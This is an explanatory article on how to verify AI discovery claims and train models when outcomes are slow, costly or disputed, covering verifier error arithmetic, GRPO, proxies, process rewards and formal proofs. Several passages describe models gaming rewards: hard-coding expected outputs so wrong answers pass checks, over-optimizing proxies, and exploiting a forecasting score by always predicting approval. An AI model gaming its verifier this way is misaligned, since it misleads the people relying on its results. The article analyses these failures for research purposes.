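# How to verify AI discovery claims when the outcome is slow, costly or disputed

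## What makes an AI discovery claim hard to verify

An AI discovery claim is an announcement that an AI system has found something nobody knew before, such as a proof, a chip design, a new material or a biological mechanism. Verifying the claim means establishing whether the result holds, whether it is new, and how much of the credit belongs to the AI. This has become a problem in its own right because candidates now take little effort to produce but, in most fields, still take a lot of work to check. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) calls this a verification bottleneck, because generative models produce hypotheses in bulk while human experts confirm them slowly, by hand.

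In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the equations of fluid flow. A mathematician alleged that the company had adopted his method after hearing of his progress, which OpenAI denies, as Howlett reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Two weeks later, Anthropic published *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). A University of Copenhagen scientist responded that his team had been sharing its research with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and that the finding matched their work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Google reported in 2021 that a learning system could arrange the blocks of a computer chip at least as well as human engineers, and outside researchers have contested the comparison.

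The *final outcome* is the result that matters, such as a patient's recovery. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in used when the final outcome is late, costly or unavailable. A *verifier* is any program, model, experiment or person that accepts or rejects a result. An *outcome reward* is a training signal based only on whether the final result succeeded, so a model earns it for a right answer however it got there.

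*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how outcomes, proxies and verifiers fit together. Battery researchers are looking for solid electrolytes, materials that would carry lithium ions through a battery in place of a liquid. The final outcome is a battery that a factory can make and that keeps working. Ionic conductivity is a proxy, since a computer simulation can estimate it long before anyone builds the battery. The simulation is one verifier, and making and measuring the material in a laboratory is another. A developer who wants to train a model by outcome reward must either wait for the battery or reward conductivity and hope that the material also meets the other requirements. A material that conducts well can still react with the electrodes or prove impossible to manufacture.

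### Late, costly or disputed

An AI discovery claim can be hard to verify because its outcome comes late, is expensive to observe, or is open to dispute about what would count as success. Each of these difficulties can occur without the others, though discussions of AI in science often treat them as one. Edmond Halley's 1705 prediction that a comet would return in 1758 cost almost nothing to check, but he died before the comet was due. A crash test takes a fraction of a second but is expensive because it destroys a prototype car.

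An AI discovery claim can be disputed even when checking it isn't slow, as with OpenAI's fluid proof. A computer has checked the proof, but Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that it seems eligible for the million-dollar prize on the problem only through a "controversial loophole". Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that many mathematicians regard the version in which no outside force pushes the fluid as the real problem. OpenAI's proof did not resolve that version.

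Delay, cost and dispute call for different remedies. A good proxy helps with delay, and cheap screening before the expensive test helps with cost. Neither does much to resolve a dispute, which requires the parties to agree on the test, preferably before anyone knows the result. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which a theorem rules out for periodic crystals. Repeating the measurement was unlikely to satisfy critics who thought the theorem had settled the matter. Bisht and colleagues recount several years of hostility before the field accepted that a crystal can be ordered without being periodic. Shechtman won the Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation.

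Time and cost vary enormously from field to field.

| Field | Decisive check | Typical time | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof assistant accepts every step | Seconds, longer for very large proofs | Almost nothing to run; writing the formal version is the real expense |
| Code | Tests, then use on real inputs | Seconds to hours | Cents to hundreds of dollars |
| Protein binding | Laboratory measurement of binding | Days to weeks | Hundreds of dollars or more per design |
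| New material | Synthesis, then identification of what came out | Months | Thousands of dollars to hundreds of thousands |
| Drug | Controlled trials in patients | Years | Tens of millions of dollars or more |

The times for proofs and materials follow Bisht and colleagues. The remaining times, and all the costs, are orders of magnitude only.

Whether a test is decisive depends on the claim. A binding measurement settles whether a protein sticks to its target, but it is only a proxy for whether the protein treats a disease. In materials science, a quantum-mechanical calculation called density functional theory is faster than synthesis, but it takes hours and gives only a proxy for whether the material is stable. Even after synthesis, someone has to interpret the sample before it counts as evidence.

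Mathematicians can rewrite a theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, a step known as *formalization*, and a program then checks the logic (top row of the table). Cornelio and colleagues give two reasons why this does not work in general for the natural sciences. First, natural scientists have no agreed set of axioms from which to derive results (quantum mechanics and gravity are not even consistent with each other). Second, translating an informal problem into a formal statement can introduce errors that a person has to catch. The second problem also arises in mathematics.

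### Five questions inside one claim

A headline such as "AI discovers new enzyme" contains at least five claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

*Is it correct?* Most verifiers address this question, including proof assistants, test suites and repeated experiments.

Repeating an experiment can't show whether its result is new. That requires a search for *prior art*, meaning earlier work, published or not, that already contains the result. AI discovery claims also carry a risk of *contamination*, which means that the answer was in the model's training data or in material someone gave it. Developers seem to check for novelty far less often than they release code. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems, most of them built for computational work, and found that 83% had released code and 38% had a reported method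 of checking novelty. The 38% is approximate because the survey's two raters agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files.

A result can be correct even when the explanation is incomplete or the reasoning behind it is flawed. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* points out that doctors have prescribed the diabetes drug metformin for decades, yet researchers are still unsure of its primary target in the body. In 1924 the astronomer Walter Sydney Adams announced that he had confirmed general relativity's prediction that gravity reddens light. The prediction was right, but his measurements and theoretical assumptions were both flawed, and Cornelio and colleagues note that critics cited the episode against Einstein for decades. Rewarding a model only for its outcomes invites such errors because its reasoning goes unchecked. Cornelio and colleagues'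 review also cites studies in which models reached correct answers through incorrect steps.

*Does it matter?* This is often the slowest of the five questions to answer. Nobody yet knows what Claude's enzyme system does, as Anthropic acknowledges, so nobody can say how important it is. That isn't a reason to dismiss it. CRISPR, now the basis of gene-editing medicines, began as an odd repeated sequence in the DNA of some bacteria, and a verifier scoring the importance of that observation at the time would have had very little evidence to use.

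The finished result rarely shows how much of the work the AI did. A claim that the AI was "autonomous" therefore needs evidence about the process, such as a record of who chose the problem, what data and hints the system received, how many attempts failed and who recognised the good one. Bisht and colleagues examined several well-known successes, including a drug candidate for an eye disease and the generation of millions of candidate crystal structures, and found that in every case people had specified the problem, supplied the data and defined what would count as success. The AI's share of the work could still have been large in these cases.

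### How much a passed check is worth

Suppose a verifier has accepted a claim. How likely is the claim to be true?

Three quantities determine the answer. Let π be the share of candidates that are true before anyone checks them. Let r be the *true-positive rate*, the share of true candidates that the verifier accepts. Let δ be the *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong results that it accepts. Out of all candidates, a fraction πr are true and accepted, and a fraction (1 − π)δ are false and accepted. Those two groups together make up everything the verifier lets through, so

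P(true, given accepted) = πr / (πr + (1 − π)δ).

Suppose 2% of a system's candidate claims are true, and a verifier accepts 90% of the true ones (r = 90%) and 5% of the false ones (δ = 5%). Of 10,000 candidates, 200 are true and 9,800 are false. The verifier accepts 180 true candidates and 490 false ones, so only about 27% of the 670 accepted claims are true. Most accepted claims are false even though the verifier rejects 95% of false candidates, because false candidates outnumber true ones by 49 to 1.

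People usually know π least well, and it varies widely between fields. Protein design is one of the easier cases. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports success rates of 22% to 35% for Claude's individual designs, against 10% to 15% in typical campaigns. These rates are the shares of designs that passed a laboratory test, so they include any false positives. If the test had the error rates in the example above, about nine in ten of the passing designs would truly bind at a 35% pass rate, but little more than half would at a 10% pass rate. A real test may have much lower error rates.

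The same arithmetic is why any announcement should include the *attempt count*, the number of problems or candidates tried, including failures. If a verifier with a 5% false-positive rate judges 100 wrong candidates independently, the chance that it accepts at least one is above 99%. A reader who sees only the accepted candidate cannot tell it from a success on the first try.

If a second verifier with the same rates checks the 670 accepted claims, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, it keeps 162 of the 180 true claims and about 25 of the 490 false ones. This raises the share of true claims to about 87%. Each such check multiplies the odds that an accepted claim is true by r/δ, which is 18 here. However, the two checks together reject 38 of the 200 true results.

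That step assumes that the second verifier's errors are unrelated to the first's. An *independent check* is one whose errors do not have the same causes as the errors of the original work or of the other checks. The 490 false claims that reached the second verifier had all passed the first, so they are not a random sample of false claims. Suppose half of them passed because of a flaw that the second verifier also misses, such as a contaminated sample or a mistaken assumption that both teams took from the same textbook. The second verifier then accepts those 245 and catches 95% of the rest, so about 257 false claims survive. True claims make up 39% of the accepted claims, compared with 87% if the checks were independent. Even if only one in ten of the 490 passed because of a shared flaw, the share falls to about 70%. If all of them did, the second check removes no false claims and still rejects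 some true ones, so the share of true claims ends up slightly lower than it was after the first check.

When AI systems review each other, their agreement can be weak evidence that a claim is correct. Models trained on much the same text tend to share blind spots, and Ding and colleagues conclude that a consensus reached purely by mutual persuasion "adds confidence without adding evidence". They cite an audit of AI judges that gave highly repeatable verdicts but were strongly influenced by the order of the answers. The votes of five such judges may provide little more evidence than the vote of one, whereas a single measurement by a different method can provide a great deal.

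### Formal proof and the laboratory

*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) builds this arithmetic into a mathematical model of an entire discovery programme. A generator proposes candidates, a verifier accepts or rejects them, the system stores the accepted candidates and retrains on them, and the cycle begins again. The model divides the generator's output into valid results that nobody has found yet, valid results already in the store, and invalid results. The formula above gives the share of genuine results among the new acceptances, if one ignores repeats and assumes that each undiscovered result is too rare to turn up twice in a batch.

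In the model, π falls as the system uses up the easy discoveries, so a false-positive rate that was once tolerable becomes too high. Suppose a laboratory tolerates one false result in every ten it accepts, and r is 90%. When π is 2%, the verifier's false-positive rate can be at most about 0.2%, 25 times lower than the 5% in the worked example. When π drops to 0.2%, the limit drops to about 0.02%. The verifier therefore has to improve as discoveries get harder to find, unless the generator also learns to produce fewer false candidates.

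How realistic that is depends on the field, and Avestimehr and colleagues contrast three. For proofs written in Lean, they set δ to zero and r to one, meaning the checker rejects every invalid proof and accepts every correct one. With δ at zero, the formula gives 100% for any π above zero, so a proof-finding system can be useful even if nearly all its attempts are wrong. This holds only relative to the formal statement, and a person still has to judge whether that statement captures the intended theorem. For molecules and materials, where the verifier is a simulation or a laboratory experiment, r may be below one and δ above zero, and the worked example applies. For the most novel scientific hypotheses, r may be close to zero, because the deciding experiment would take years or need instruments that do not exist. Whenever r falls below δ, a claim that has passed the check is less likely to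 be true than one picked at random from the unchecked claims.

When checking a candidate costs far more than generating one, a faster generator adds almost no discoveries. Suppose a project has a budget of $1 million, generates candidates for $1 each and checks every one for $1,000, with π and r as in the worked example. It can afford 999 candidates, which yield about 18 genuine discoveries. Free generation would still yield about 18, while halving the price of a check would yield about 36. A generator whose candidates are more often true would also help, as would a cheap way to rank candidates before the expensive test.

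The model makes assumptions that real laboratories do not always meet. It treats the candidates in a batch as independent draws, and the verifier's decisions as independent of one another once the candidates are fixed. Avestimehr and colleagues list correlated errors and slow verification among the things they leave out, so their model does not cover the overlap calculation above or the wait for a drug trial. They also treat discoveries as separate items drawn from a fixed set of valid ones. This is reasonable for theorems in Lean, but it does not cover disputed claims, where experts disagree about which items belong in the set and π, r and δ therefore have no agreed values.

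If the verifier accepts a false result and the system is then retrained on it, the generator may become more likely to produce that result and others like it. Avestimehr and colleagues show that tying each update to a fixed base distribution, for example by replaying the original data, limits how far the generator can drift. The false result still stays in the store until someone finds and removes it.

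## Training models when the real outcome comes late

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and making the behaviour behind high scores more likely. This takes many scored attempts. One of the training runs described below needs 128 for each update, and no developer could afford to run 128 clinical trials for a single update. Developers therefore either train on tasks they can check quickly, hoping the skill carries over, or base the reward on something they can measure sooner than the real outcome.

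### How one update works

A common approach compares a model's attempts at a problem with one another. Its best-known version is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO.

1. The model attempts the same problem several times, often eight. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A verifier gives each attempt a reward. With a pure outcome reward, this is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.
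3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The difference is the attempt's *advantage*, A_i = R_i − (R_1 + … + R_G)/G, where G is the number of attempts in the group.
4. The program adjusts the model to make the tokens (word fragments) of attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. A cap on each change keeps one batch from altering the model too much.

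If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average reward is 0.125. The success gets an advantage of 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the update reinforces a successful attempt's mistakes as well as its good moves. Over many short calculations, this effect averages out. In an investigation with fifty steps, separating the steps that mattered from those that didn't takes far more attempts.

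The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can exaggerate small differences. *Long-MDR* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares each attempt only with the others in its group and skips the division. Two attempts with rewards of 0.80 and 0.30 then get advantages of +0.50 and −0.50, while two attempts 0.02 apart get +0.02 and −0.02. GRPO's division would turn both pairs into +1 and −1, so a gap that might be noise would count as much as a large one.

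### When success is rare

If all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the model succeeds on 1% of attempts, the chance that a group of eight contains no success is 0.99^8, or about 92%. A batch of 16 such groups contains just over one useful group on average, and more than a quarter of batches contain none.

When attempts are long, a wasted batch uses a lot of computing time. In *ScienceIDE*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to repair scientific software, using batches of this size. They report that a representative update took 53.5 minutes on 24 graphics processors. Larger groups don't solve the problem, because the model still needs 100 attempts, on average, to produce a success. A group of 64 has a 47% chance of containing one.

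Tasks can also become too easy. In one ScienceIDE run, the share of groups with identical rewards rose from 10% to 47.5% while the average reward roughly doubled, presumably because every attempt succeeded in more of the groups. Training works best on tasks the model solves some of the time. An open problem may not be one of them, since nobody knows whether the model's success rate is above zero.

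Partial credit helps because attempts can then receive different rewards even when none fully succeeds. Geng and colleagues score a repair as (r − f)/(1 − f), where r measures how well the repaired program agrees with the correct one and f is the broken program's score, so leaving the bug alone gets a reward of 0. If the broken program scores 0.6 and the repaired one 0.8, the reward is 0.5.

Another remedy is to make early training easier. Tang and colleagues trained agents that search the web and inspect images over up to 75 rounds of tool use. Early in training, the agents made poor use of so many rounds, and their rewards rose very slowly. The researchers used a stronger model as a teacher for the first few updates. The agents still wrote every attempt, but the teacher rated their tokens, and its ratings counted for more when an attempt had scored badly. The researchers also started with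 a lower limit on rounds and raised it as the agents improved. A teacher is of limited use for discovery, though, because it can only pass on what it can already do.

### When the verifier is wrong

The previous section's arithmetic for accepted claims also applies to rewarded attempts, but here the model learns from each wrong one. If 1% of attempts are right and another 0.5% are wrong but accepted, a third of the rewarded attempts are wrong, even though the verifier rejected 99.5% of the wrong attempts.

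The share of rewarded answers that are wrong can also grow during training. Right answers often need a new idea for each problem, whereas a trick such as hard-coding the expected output may work on many problems. Suppose 1% of attempts are right and 0.5% are wrong but accepted, and each round of training raises the first rate by half and doubles the second. After three rounds the rates are about 3.4% and 4%, so most rewarded attempts are wrong. The verifier hasn't changed, but the model now produces more of the wrong answers that the verifier misses, so a false-positive rate measured before training no longer applies.

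Unfairly marking an attempt as a failure also harms training, as the ScienceIDE experiments show. The verifier compiled the repaired program, ran a scientific simulation and compared the physical results with trusted ones. It scored an attempt only at the end, which could take tens of turns and tens of thousands of tokens to reach. An attempt that reached the limit on turns or text scored zero, the same as a failed repair.

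This gave the model an incentive to shorten its attempts. A cut-off attempt had a negative advantage whenever another attempt in its group received a reward, and the longest attempts were often on the hardest repairs. The average turn shrank from 1,125 tokens to 327. The model did less in each turn, so it took more turns, rising from about 35 per attempt to 49.5 with a limit of 50. More attempts then hit the limit and scored zero. The average reward rose from 0.339 to 0.573 before falling to 0.078.

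Geng and colleagues fixed this by counting the cut-off attempts in the group average but not training on their tokens. In a group with three successes, two completed failures and three cut-off attempts, the average is 0.375. The successes therefore get +0.625, the completed failures get −0.375, and the cut-off attempts have no direct effect on the model. In a run with this fix, the reward rose from 0.487 to 0.914 and the share of cut-off attempts fell from 28.9% to 2.3%. This comparison rests on only two runs, but the shrinking turns in the failed run fit the explanation well.

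The fixed method also did well on repair tasks kept out of training. The average reward rose from 0.357 to 0.857 on plasma physics code and from 0.286 to 0.571 on ocean chemistry code. But there were only 14 and 21 test tasks, respectively. The instructions also gave the file, line and type of bug, so the model had to work out what the code should compute but did not have to find the fault.

### Proxies

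Models can be trained on proxies for the real outcome, some of which medicine calls surrogate endpoints. The danger is over-optimization, in which the proxy score keeps improving after the real outcome has started to get worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimized language models against the imitations. Both scores rose at first, but with further optimization the large model's score fell while the imitation's kept rising. When they generated many answers and kept the one the imitation scored highest, the gain in the large model's score roughly followed d(α − βd), where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's and α and β are fitted constants. This gain peaks at d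 = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. The decline was less severe when the imitation models were larger.

Tang and colleagues saw something similar in a run that allowed 75 rounds from the start and kept the teacher. The measured gap between student and teacher kept shrinking while scores on test questions fell. This failure is harder to notice than the ScienceIDE collapse because the number that training is supposed to improve keeps improving. Developers can only catch it with a second measurement that the training doesn't use.

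Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Investigate Next*, built such a measurement into a study of research agents. One model chose the next investigation and another carried it out. The reward for each choice was the increase in the best proxy score so far. If the proxy score went from 0.2 to 0.5, then 0.4, then 0.7, the rewards were 0.3, 0 and 0.2. A failed experiment carried no penalty, and the rewards added up to the total improvement. The model that chose investigations also learned to forecast how much improvement remained, so that a choice could get credit for progress that came several investigations later. A separate "gold" evaluation scored the final submission, and the agent never saw this evaluation while working.

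The table gives gold results for agents that trained separately in each of four environments. From left to right, the columns cover finding formulas that fit data, discovering physical laws, working out which variables cause which, and improving neural network designs. The figures are tasks solved out of 100, or wins in 100 paired comparisons with the untrained agent.

| Training reward | Formulas | Physical laws | Causal networks | Network design (wins) |
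|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 50 | 8 | 76 | – |
| Proxy improvement | 60 | 10 | 48 | 58 |
| Final gold success | 65 | 6 | 56 | 49 |

Proxy training helped in three environments and badly hurt the agent in the fourth. The loss is also the clearest result in that row. If one treats the tasks as independent, the drop from 76 to 48 is about four standard errors, and none of the three gains reaches two. (A task-by-task comparison might be more precise.)

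The training method seems to be at least part of the reason for the drop. Training on gold success also lowered the causal-network score, to 56, while a version that used separate models for deciding and forecasting reached 84 when trained on the proxy. Samanta and colleagues say their results don't establish when proxy training will improve the real outcome, or how well it works when the proxy is systematically misleading. They do describe a familiar failure, in which a more elaborate formula can fit the proxy data better but extrapolate worse.

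### Process rewards

A *process reward* scores the steps of an attempt. It gives the model more to learn from than a single score at the end, and it can reward a good step in an attempt that later fails. But it is hard to decide which steps are good.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-PRM*, trained a model to score steps in scientific problem-solving, including calls to chemistry software and web searches. Their labels came largely from known answers. A model continued from each step to the end several times, and the step counted as good only if enough of those continuations reached the right answer. Process rewards of this kind therefore still depend on outcomes, which the developer collects beforehand from solved questions. The labels also depend on the model that writes the continuations, because a sound but unfamiliar step gets a bad label if that model can't reach the right answer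 from it.

Zhao and colleagues used the resulting scorer to train an 8-billion-parameter model. For comparison, they trained the same model with an outcome reward model, which had learned from the same data to judge only final results. On molecular biology questions, the model trained with process rewards scored 54.6 and the one trained with outcome rewards scored 40.2. The gap was much smaller on chemistry (68.9 against 65.2) and laboratory protocols (69.6 against 68.7), so most of the evidence for process rewards here comes from one benchmark. Because both reward models were learned approximations, the comparison doesn't show that scoring steps works better than checking the actual answer when that is possible.

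A training program can also give credit for individual steps. *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each data-analysis task a hidden map of required steps, such as inspecting the data, fitting a model and testing it, and of which steps must come before others. With N required steps, each accepted step earns 1/(N + 1), as does a valid final submission. The program then calculates each attempt's advantage on a turn, which is its reward minus the average reward of all attempts on that turn. If N is 4 and two attempts out of eight complete a step on their third turn, those two earn 0.2 each and the other six earn nothing. The average is 0.05, so the two have an advantage of +0.15 and the others −0.05.

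The original 14-billion-parameter model passed 32.4% of the tests in DataSciBench, a set of data-science tasks. Imitating verified demonstrations gave the largest gain, raising the pass rate to 46.8%. Adding reinforcement learning raised it further, to 49.5% with one reward for the whole attempt and 56.3% with turn-level rewards.

The map also limits what the model can learn. The verifier credits a turn only if it completes exactly one of the steps that are currently open, so a model gets no credit for sensibly combining two analyses in one piece of code or for finding a valid route that the map leaves out. Ten domain experts reviewed the maps, but Xu and colleagues still call accepted progress a proxy for scientific quality. These limits may be acceptable in routine statistics, but in a discovery the unexpected route may be what matters most.

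### Model judges and rubrics

When no program can check a step, developers often have another model judge it. Zhao and colleagues tested several judges using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both rejecting good steps and accepting bad ones. GPT-5-Mini scored 0.83 on ordinary reasoning steps and 0.53 on steps that used a tool. Much of this difference probably comes from the mix of good and bad steps in the two sets, because random guessing dropped almost as far, from 0.61 to 0.35. Zhao and colleagues instead take the difference as a sign that general judges struggle with scientific tools. Developers should be more worried that GPT-5-Mini beat guessing by only about 0.2 on either kind of step. Zhao and colleagues' own scorer reached just 0.56 on steps with tools.

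The judges also had to tell real scientific papers from fabricated citations. The last column of this table gives the ratio by which a judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that a citation is real.

| Judge | Genuine papers accepted | Fabricated papers accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 68% | 95% | 0.7 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 18% | 13% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39% | 17% | 2.3 |
| Sci-PRM | 54% | 12% | 4.6 |

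Llama accepted fabricated papers more often than genuine ones, so training on its decisions would encourage fabrication. GPT-5-Mini caught most of the fakes but also rejected most of the genuine papers, so its acceptance was weak evidence that a paper was genuine. The specialized scorer did best but still rejected nearly half the genuine papers.

A judge's main advantage is speed. On molecular biology steps that needed tools, running the real tools took an average of 283 seconds, mostly spent waiting for outside services, and was 86% accurate. Zhao and colleagues' scorer took 0.76 seconds and was 76% accurate, so a developer could score about 370 steps in the time it takes to check one with the real tools. The lower accuracy may be acceptable for ranking candidates. Training on the judge's scores is riskier, because the model can learn to make whatever errors the judge consistently misses.

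A rubric breaks the judgement into specific items. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Apodex Discovery*, describe TRACES, a benchmark that scores both how an AI system conducts an investigation and what it produces. They did not train models on its scores. The rubric has 25 items, including whether the system grounded its claims in evidence and considered alternatives. Three models apply it without seeing the outcome. One proposes a mark and quotes the record in support, a second argues for a different mark, and a third settles any remaining disagreement.

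Wang and colleagues compared these marks with hidden outcomes for 409 attempts and found a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.65 for tasks in training and running language models, but only 0.24 for designing the protein shells of viruses that carry gene therapies. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, the attempt with the better marks also has the better outcome in about 73% of pairs at a correlation of 0.65 and 58% at 0.24, compared with 50% by chance. The rubric was therefore least informative on the work closest to slow laboratory science, where developers most need a substitute for the real outcome. However, these figures pool tasks with different scoring scales, and agreement within a single task was often better, with a median near 0.5.

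Rubrics can also help a system correct its work. Wang and colleagues took 434 attempts with weak marks, wrote notes on the faults without revealing the answers, and reran the tasks with those notes. Outcome scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.155 on average. But no comparison group tried again without notes, and weak attempts tend to improve on a second try. In one case, the system had to estimate how many valuable documents a collection held. It first assumed a size for each source and arrived at 108. Following the notes, it then measured the overlap between samples and arrived at 2,471. The second method was much sounder, but its estimate was still 64% above the true number, 1,505.

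### Simulators

A model trained against a simulator is less able to succeed with a merely plausible explanation, but a simulator can still miss errors. In one ScienceIDE task, an agent has to rebuild a routine that sets the time step of a plasma simulation. Two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote code that ran but left out a rule for keeping the previous time step. The results matched the reference at low resolution but diverged at high resolution, so a verifier that ran only the low-resolution case would have accepted the code.

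The agents' own tests did not reliably show whether a repair had worked. In another task, a successful repair and an unsuccessful one both passed tests that compared repeated runs of the same repaired code. These tests checked only whether the code gave consistent results, so they missed the bug that remained after the unsuccessful repair.

ScienceIDE's simulators also reward agreement with existing software. When Geng and colleagues had a model review the failures of the same two AI systems, mismatches with the reference program's conventions made up 71% of Fable's failures and 65% of Astra's. That's a fair standard for a repair task, since the other parts of the program rely on those conventions. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that it could penalize a legitimate alternative in discovery, and they say they have not yet tested how easily a model could exploit the checks. Checking for agreement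 also can't reveal an error in the reference program.

### Past questions with known answers

Developers can avoid the wait by using slow outcomes that are already known. For example, a developer can take a drug trial that ended last month, show the model only what people knew before the trial began, and score its forecast immediately. The same method works for elections, prices and anything else with a clear result. To prevent the result from leaking to the model, the developer has to pick outcomes more recent than the model's training data and give any search tool the same cut-off date.

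The scoring rule affects whether a model learns to report its confidence accurately. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecast of p has an expected penalty of 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is lowest at p = 0.7, the true probability. If the penalty is the absolute difference instead, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42 and a forecast of 1 has an expected penalty of only 0.30, so a model trained on that rule would learn to overstate its confidence.

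Forecasts largely avoid the problem of rare success, since eight attempts at a question will usually give slightly different probabilities and therefore earn different rewards. Luck is a bigger problem. When an event with a 30% chance happens, the update reinforces whichever attempt gave it the highest probability, even if its reasoning was the worst. Such errors cancel out only over many questions, and hundreds of questions decided by one recession or election don't cancel them as well as the same number of independent questions would.

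In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions. They found that it matched or beat OpenAI's much larger o1 in accuracy and had far better calibration, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often events happened.

TRACES applies the idea to medicine, again only as a test. The system is given a drug, a disease and the evidence up to a fixed date, and predicts how far the drug will get on a scale from 0 (failed in the first phase of trials, or never got beyond preclinical work) to 1 (approved). Predictions are scored so that random guessing gets 0 and perfect prediction gets 100. GPT-5.5 scored 53.8 without any tools and 56.3 with biomedical databases and software. The same tools raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 54.2 to 61.8. These scores are averages over three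 runs on 100 drug–disease pairs.

Developers should be wary of using this score unchanged as a reward. It uses the plain difference, and for drugs still in development it penalizes only forecasts that fall below the stage already reached. A forecast of 1 therefore incurs no penalty for any drug still in trials, and reinforcement learning would tend to teach a model to exploit this. Wang and colleagues' historical collection contains 10,427 concluded drug programmes, but only those that ended after a model's training cut-off are safe to use, so the supply of data is also limited. Predicting which drugs will work is also a different skill from inventing them, though a good forecaster could help decide which to test.

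### Does the skill carry over?

Almost all the training gains above come from tasks that a computer can score quickly. ScienceIDE gave its verifier at most 15 minutes, and Samanta and colleagues have not tried investigations that last hours or days. The causal-network tasks have known answers, which are delayed only because the researchers withheld them. People disagree about whether the gains apply to work that nobody can check soon.

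Training may teach models general research habits. Samanta and colleagues trained one deciding model on three of their environments and tested it on the fourth, causal networks. It solved 84 tasks, compared with 76 for the untrained model and 48 for the model trained directly on causal networks. According to a model judge that compared 400 pairs of investigations, training also raised the share containing a test between competing ideas from 16.8% to 28.0%, and cut the share stuck on minor variants of an unproductive idea from 33.5% to 18.8%. Those habits would be useful in a laboratory too. Xu and colleagues' model also improved at proposing hypotheses from unfamiliar scientific data. Its score on the DiscoveryBench benchmark rose from 20.0 to 35.2, although the task is fairly different from the step-by-step analyses it trained on.

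Each of these results has limitations. The model that did well on causal networks had already practised forecasting progress on them, so the environment was not entirely new to it. The evidence about habits comes from a model judge, and Samanta and colleagues don't claim that the habits caused the better scores. They also found that being more willing to make big changes hurt performance on tasks that called for patient refinement. DiscoveryBench compares a model's hypotheses with known ones, and GPT-5 Mini did the grading.

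Skills learned on one checkable task sometimes fail to transfer to another. On DABStep, a set of business data problems, Xu and colleagues' model improved only from 12.4% to 17.8%, while a smaller model trained for general data analysis scored 38.9%. Geng and colleagues report broader transfer, with models improving on other benchmarks after learning to imitate successful repairs of scientific code, but they screened 33 benchmark set-ups and highlighted the 15 results that gained at least three points. On fresh questions, one model's score at sorting words rose from 27% to 63%, while its score at repairing Python code fell from 86% to 78%, a drop that could be chance because there were only 36 questions. Geng and colleagues say that their work does not establish transfer to unfamiliar scientific software.

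There is decent evidence that training transfers between closely related checkable tasks, but very little for or against transfer to slow ones. The disagreement is hard to settle because measuring transfer to an uncheckable task requires a way to check it. The closest thing to a direct test is to train on quick tasks, record predictions about slow ones, and wait for the outcomes. TRACES includes a suitable problem, in which a system ranks compounds that might protect neurons in a model of Parkinson's disease. The top-ranked compounds are due to be tested in a cell-survival experiment that has no results yet. If someone submitted rankings from the same AI model before and after training it on checkable tasks, the experiment could show whether the training had helped.

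## Checking a mathematical proof

Mathematicians can check a result in several ways, which take anywhere from seconds of computer time to months of expert work. Testing a counterexample by direct calculation takes the least work, and running a finished formal proof through a proof assistant such as Lean also takes little. Having experts read the argument takes more, and having other mathematicians prove the result again in their own way often takes the most.

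### Testing a counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, such as F(x, y) = (x + y², y). A map's Jacobian determinant, computed from its derivatives, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks small regions near each point. For this map the determinant is 1·1 − 2y·0 = 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, (u, v) → (u − v², v), undoes it. The conjecture is that every polynomial map over the complex numbers whose determinant is a non-zero constant has a polynomial inverse.

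In July 2026 a counterexample from Anthropic's AI model Fable showed that the conjecture is false in three dimensions. It is also false in every higher dimension, because one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. Checking the counterexample means calculating that the determinant is a non-zero constant and that two different points map to the same place, so no inverse can exist. Neither calculation depends on how the model found the counterexample. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

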